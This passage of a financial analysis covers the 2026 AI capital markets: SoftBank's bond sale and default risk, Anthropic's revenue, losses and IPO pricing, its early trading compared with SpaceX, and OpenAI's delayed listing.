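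In the week of the sale, insuring SoftBank's debt for five years cost more than 4% of the insured amount per year, up from about 2.8% in June. The approximation used above for CoreWeave, which assumes that lenders lose half their money in a default, gives a 33% chance of SoftBank defaulting within five years, up from 24% in June. Three weeks later, the same method gave 63% for CoreWeave. Lenders saw SoftBank as safer than CoreWeave, but they were far from confident that it would repay its debt.

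Some investors stayed away. James Athey, a bond fund manager at Marlborough, told Reuters that his fund was not buying junk bonds then and would not start with a borrower "so concentrated and so all-in". David Gibson of MST Financial compared SoftBank's bet on OpenAI to putting everything on red or black at roulette.

Goswami's contrast between SoftBank's bonds and SB Energy's shares is therefore less clear. SoftBank is closer to OpenAI, but it was also selling debt rather than shares, and its lenders have a claim on a large group with listed assets. SB Energy might have found buyers for its own bonds at 9.75%. The bond sale shows that lenders would finance SoftBank at a high interest rate, but not that investors preferred AI developers to data centers.

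By 14 October SoftBank's shares had fallen 38% from their June record, and the cost of insuring its debt had risen 24% over the same period. If Reuters measured that rise from the same June level, the cost would have been about 3.5% a year. That is lower than in the week of the sale, so lenders had not become noticeably more worried by then. CoreWeave's shares crashed later on 14 October.

### Anthropic's revenue and losses

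Anthropic's IPO is fairer to compare with the postponed ones, since all of them offered shares. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing on 1 June and said the IPO would depend on market conditions. It published its prospectus on 26 October and opened its roadshow on 10 November, as soon as the 15-day waiting period allowed.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier. Its operating loss narrowed from $2.1 billion to $693 million, and its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic also reported an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion, which excludes share-based pay and gifts to charity.

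Growth then slowed. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The table's revenue figures for the first two quarters follow from these numbers.

| 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | About $4.7 billion | −13% |
| Second quarter | About $11.6 billion | 19% |
| Third quarter | $16.8 billion | 11% |

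The implied figures fit the $1.6 billion adjusted profit for the half-year. Revenue had grown by almost 150% between the first and second quarters, so growth of 45% disappointed some investors. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown mainly on a period in which OpenAI's models compared well with Anthropic's. Sales picked up again in October. Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from about $71 billion in late September to $81 billion at the end of October.

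Anthropic's net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, one of the largest any company has ever recorded. Of this, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on convertible notes. As with SB Energy's warrants, Anthropic recorded the charge because its shares had risen in value, and it paid no cash. The charge matters to shareholders because noteholders receive part of the company's gain in value, but it does not mean Anthropic was running out of money. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion out of the $141 billion it had raised.

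Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are a larger risk. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that a draft prospectus from September showed $518 billion of them, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Mowshowitz puts the total in the October filing at roughly $800 billion, or ten years of revenue at October's pace. Paying that in equal parts over ten years would use up all of Anthropic's current revenue, so the company has to keep growing, just as SB Energy has to keep building.

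These promises, including Nscale's contract in West Virginia, are also the backlog of Anthropic's suppliers. A fund that buys Anthropic's shares expects Anthropic to be able to pay its suppliers, so it should not turn down a supplier for fear that Anthropic will default. The fund may still prefer Anthropic, because Anthropic's shareholders keep the extra profit if AI does better than expected, while a supplier's rent stays the same. It may also doubt that the supplier can finish the building.

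### From $2 trillion to $83 a share

Anthropic's IPO could easily have been postponed too. *Anthropic IPO Valuation Talks Drop to $1.3 Trillion* (2026) relays reports from Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal that the company's expected valuation fell quickly. Investors and bankers had discussed $2 trillion in early October, then $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed investors on its finances. On 5 November technology shares crashed, and the figure under discussion fell to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion. Three large investors wanted a lower price, and one suggested a valuation closer to $1 trillion. A smaller or later IPO seemed possible, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic IPO faces valuation cut after $2.5 trillion rout*.

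Anthropic cut its price before it opened the order book. On 10 November it offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, valuing the company at up to $1.4 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). According to Parekh (2026, *AI*), banks had received terms for a slightly larger and more expensive deal the night before, but Anthropic withdrew it within hours.

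Orders then pushed the price up. *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026) reported that by 17 November Anthropic was steering investors towards the top of the range or higher. The next day Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 per share and raised the number of shares to 980 million. The IPO brought in $81.3 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The banks also received a 30-day option to buy another 147 million shares, worth $12.2 billion at the IPO price.

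| Date in 2026 | Share price | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | None yet | $2 trillion, in early discussions |
| 6 November | None yet | $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, in discussions |
| 10 November | $70 to $78 | $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion |
| 18 November, IPO price | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | About $1.74 trillion |
| 3 December, close | About $82.79 | About $1.49 trillion |
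| 4 December, close | $91.88 | About $1.65 trillion |

(The last three valuations use the share count implied by the price range, about 18 billion.)

Jay Ritter, the IPO researcher who doubted Oura's explanation, said companies were withdrawing because they asked too much. "It's a question of price," he told Chittum (2026) in *Is Anthropic the IPO market's last hope for 2026?* Anthropic's IPO supports this. The top of its range was 30% below the figure discussed in early October, a deeper cut than Firmus considered before it withdrew.

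A lower valuation also diluted Anthropic's owners less than it would have diluted SB Energy's or Nscale's. To raise $80 billion, Anthropic had to sell 4% of itself at a valuation of $2 trillion, or 5.3% at $1.5 trillion. Nscale needed more money for its size and would have had to sell about 7 percentage points more of itself at the price investors offered, so it had much more reason to hold out for a higher price.

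Investors had less reason to wonder why insiders wanted to sell in Anthropic's IPO than in Oura's, because almost all the shares Anthropic offered were new. Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million shares, or 2.4% of the offer, for about $2 billion, while the company raised $79.4 billion before fees. Insiders were to sell 73% of the shares in Oura's IPO.

Investors also accepted very little control. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board. Some institutions had objected when Holtec's founder kept 99% of the votes. Investors seem to tolerate weak voting rights when they want the shares badly enough, so voting rights alone probably did not stop Holtec's IPO.

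### The first two weeks of trading, and SpaceX

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, fell to around $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index of all shares on the Nasdaq exchange, lost 2.3% that day and that US indexes reached seven-month lows. At the closing price, the 980 million shares were worth $13.9 billion more than buyers had paid for them. Hanley's study would predict this kind of first-day gain for an IPO priced above its range.

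The gain did not last. The shares rose 10.98% on Friday 4 December to close at $91.88, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026), so they must have closed at about $82.79 the day before, just below the IPO price. Even after Friday's rise, investors who had bought at the first-day opening price were down 18%.

SpaceX, the only other IPO of comparable size, also started well.

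| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Month of IPO | June | November |
| Amount raised | $75 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Valuation at the IPO price | $1.77 trillion | About $1.5 trillion |
| First-day gain | About 19% | 17% |
| Later price, compared with the IPO price | 20% below at the end of July | 11% above on 4 December |

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the amounts raised. SpaceX's first-day gain is an estimate based on its valuations before and after trading. SpaceX's shares went from that gain to a 20% loss in under two months, so Anthropic's record IPO and good first day are weak evidence of what its shares will be worth in spring.

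### Why investors bought Anthropic's shares

One explanation is that Anthropic was offering investors an existing business, whereas SB Energy, Firmus and Nscale were mostly offering plans. The table compares the valuation each company sought, or in Anthropic's case received, with a year of revenue at roughly its latest pace.

| Company | Valuation divided by yearly revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|
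| Oura | Nearly 10 | Postponed |
| Holtec | 18 | Postponed |
| Anthropic | 19 | Completed |
| Nscale | About 45 | Postponed |
| SB Energy | About 210 | Postponed |
| Firmus | About 600 | Withdrawn |

Revenue clearly separates Anthropic from the three companies below it, but not from Holtec or Oura, which were both profitable and no more expensive relative to revenue. Growth probably sets Anthropic apart from those two. If Anthropic's revenue doubled in a year, its shares would cost less than ten times revenue. Its revenue had recently grown much faster than that, while Oura's had grown by 74%.

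Anthropic's customers were also more varied than SB Energy's. Its five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, while OpenAI rents almost everything SB Energy has leased out. But nearly half of Anthropic's revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, companies that compete with it.

Anthropic and SoftBank also benefited from the scarcity of shares in leading AI developers. Anthropic was the first company to go public whose main business is developing leading AI models. A fund could already buy Alphabet or SpaceX, but most of the money would go into advertising, rockets or satellites. SoftBank offered a stake in OpenAI mixed with debt and other investments. Anthropic sold only about 5% of its shares in the IPO, and Amazon and Google stood to own more than a quarter of the company. Data center companies lacked this advantage,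 since a fund that disliked SB Energy's price could wait for DayOne or Switch. However, Anthropic's shares were just as scarce on 3 December, when they fell below $83, so scarcity alone cannot keep the price up.

*Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors. That share is worth about $16 billion, more than three times what SB Energy wanted from all its investors. Many individuals have used Claude, but few have heard of Firmus. Individuals also tend to accept the price they are offered, and selling to them leaves the banks fewer shares to place with funds that bargain. In the summer, OpenAI's advisers feared that individuals had lost interest after SpaceX's shares fell. If they were right, interest had recovered by November.

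Funds that track a stock index have to buy a company's shares once it joins the index, whatever the price. They could not buy Anthropic's shares before it listed, so they could have affected the $83 price only indirectly, because a fund manager who expects forced buyers later will pay a little more now. This would have helped any very large company, including OpenAI or SpaceX, as much as Anthropic, but it would have helped Holtec much less.

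Seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock at the IPO price. As suppliers, they had commercial reasons to invest, as Nvidia did in Firmus's case. But this money came on top of the $81.3 billion, so the public offering did not depend on it.

### Competition for the same money

Anthropic may also have benefited because other companies delayed their IPOs. KSL reported that some were reluctant to compete with it for investors' money and attention. A fund that wants $500 million of Anthropic shares has to keep cash free or sell something else, and in the meantime it may decide against ordering $50 million of a smaller company's shares. Its analysts also have limited time, and Anthropic's prospectus was more than 300 pages long.

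The smaller companies' absence probably helped Anthropic only a little, since SB Energy, Holtec, Oura, Firmus, AirTrunk and Nscale together wanted about $18 billion to $20 billion, less than a quarter of what Anthropic raised. OpenAI's absence mattered more. If OpenAI had sold 5% of its shares at the $1 trillion valuation Altman wanted, it would have raised $50 billion from many of the same funds and removed much of Anthropic's scarcity value.

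The effect in the other direction may have been larger, because $81.3 billion is about two-thirds of the $125 billion that Renaissance Capital had expected all IPOs to raise by the end of the year. Even so, competition with Anthropic explains the October delays better than the September ones, because Holtec postponed its IPO almost two months before Anthropic's roadshow.

Small companies with no part in the AI supply chain also struggled. Chittum reported that in the week of 19 October the Chinese manufacturer Kepuni gave up a $15 million IPO and the space company Gravitics cut its $50 million offering by 60%. He also wrote on 21 October that the South Korean AI company Elice had fallen 32% on its first day of trading, the country's worst debut for a company raising over $100 million. This conflicts with the Reuters report that Elice shelved its listing that night, unless Reuters meant a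 separate listing elsewhere. Either way, investors did not want the shares at the price Elice had hoped for.

Matt Kennedy of Renaissance Capital expected Anthropic's IPO to help other companies. He told Chittum that investors who make money on one IPO put it into the next, and he thought the benefit could last into 2027. But investors who bought at $83 had a 17% paper gain by the first evening and had lost that whole gain two weeks later. By 3 December Nscale had moved its IPO to 2027, and SB Energy still had no date.

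### OpenAI's decision to wait

OpenAI did not attempt an IPO. On 11 September Altman told Fortune's editor-in-chief that, with so much happening in AI safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Asked about 2027, he replied, "I would say not 2026." *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) connects his remarks to the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic that week and publicly accused AI companies of moving too fast. Altman said OpenAI had work to do on safety and on cooperation between the industry and governments.

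The timing suggests that safety was not the original reason for the delay. At the start of August, more than a month before Coxon resigned, OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027, and its advisers were worried about small investors. Altman may have come to see safety as a further reason to wait. Garfinkle took the safety concerns seriously but wondered whether the industry found it easier to talk about distant catastrophes than about its present problems.

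Anthropic faced the same public alarm, and Coxon had worked there. It still went public ten weeks later, and warned of "existential risks to society" in its prospectus. Safety fears therefore did not make an IPO impossible, though Altman could still have thought one unwise.

Albergotti (2026), in *The real reason not to IPO*, points to OpenAI's and Anthropic's origins as research laboratories, without the pressure of revenue targets or Wall Street analysts. A listed company has to report its results every quarter, and its managers may find it harder to hold back a product or spend heavily on research that will not pay off for years. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes, so they can resist some of that pressure.

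Like Oura, OpenAI had enough money to delay its listing, although its bills were far larger. Investors had put more than $180 billion into it, and SoftBank was borrowing to put in more. But SoftBank had hoped to raise cash from the listings of OpenAI and SB Energy, and had to rely more on debt when neither went ahead.

OpenAI never offered a price, so its decision is not evidence that investors had turned against leading AI developers or that they would have paid $1 trillion.

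### How long the first-order trades held up

Goswami's description was reasonable on 22 September. Besides SoftBank's bonds, the large cloud companies had sold over $200 billion of debt in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before. Shares in companies that benefited directly from AI construction had beaten the rest of the market over the summer.

Chip stocks were also falling by the middle of October. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost about a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Chip stocks fell much further than the market as a whole.

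The worst day was 5 November, when the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. The Nasdaq 100, which contains the exchange's largest companies outside finance, fell 6.4%. Nolan attributes the selling to the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, which made investors fear stricter regulation of AI and closer scrutiny of data center construction. By then, political opposition to data centers was hurting the largest AI companies as well as developers and power suppliers. Nvidia fell another 4% on 9 November because its board had opened an investigation into reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted its chief executive.

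On 4 December the Nasdaq Composite closed at 24,187, slightly below its level after the November crash, Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*. Anthropic's shares gained 11% that day, unlike chip stocks, so investors were still willing to treat it differently from other AI companies.

The largest AI companies could still raise money in November, while Nscale and SB Energy could not do so on terms they would accept. But the value of existing AI investments had fallen at both ends of the supply chain. Anthropic sold its shares during that decline because it sought a valuation about a third below the $2 trillion discussed in early talks, then raised it partway back as orders came in.
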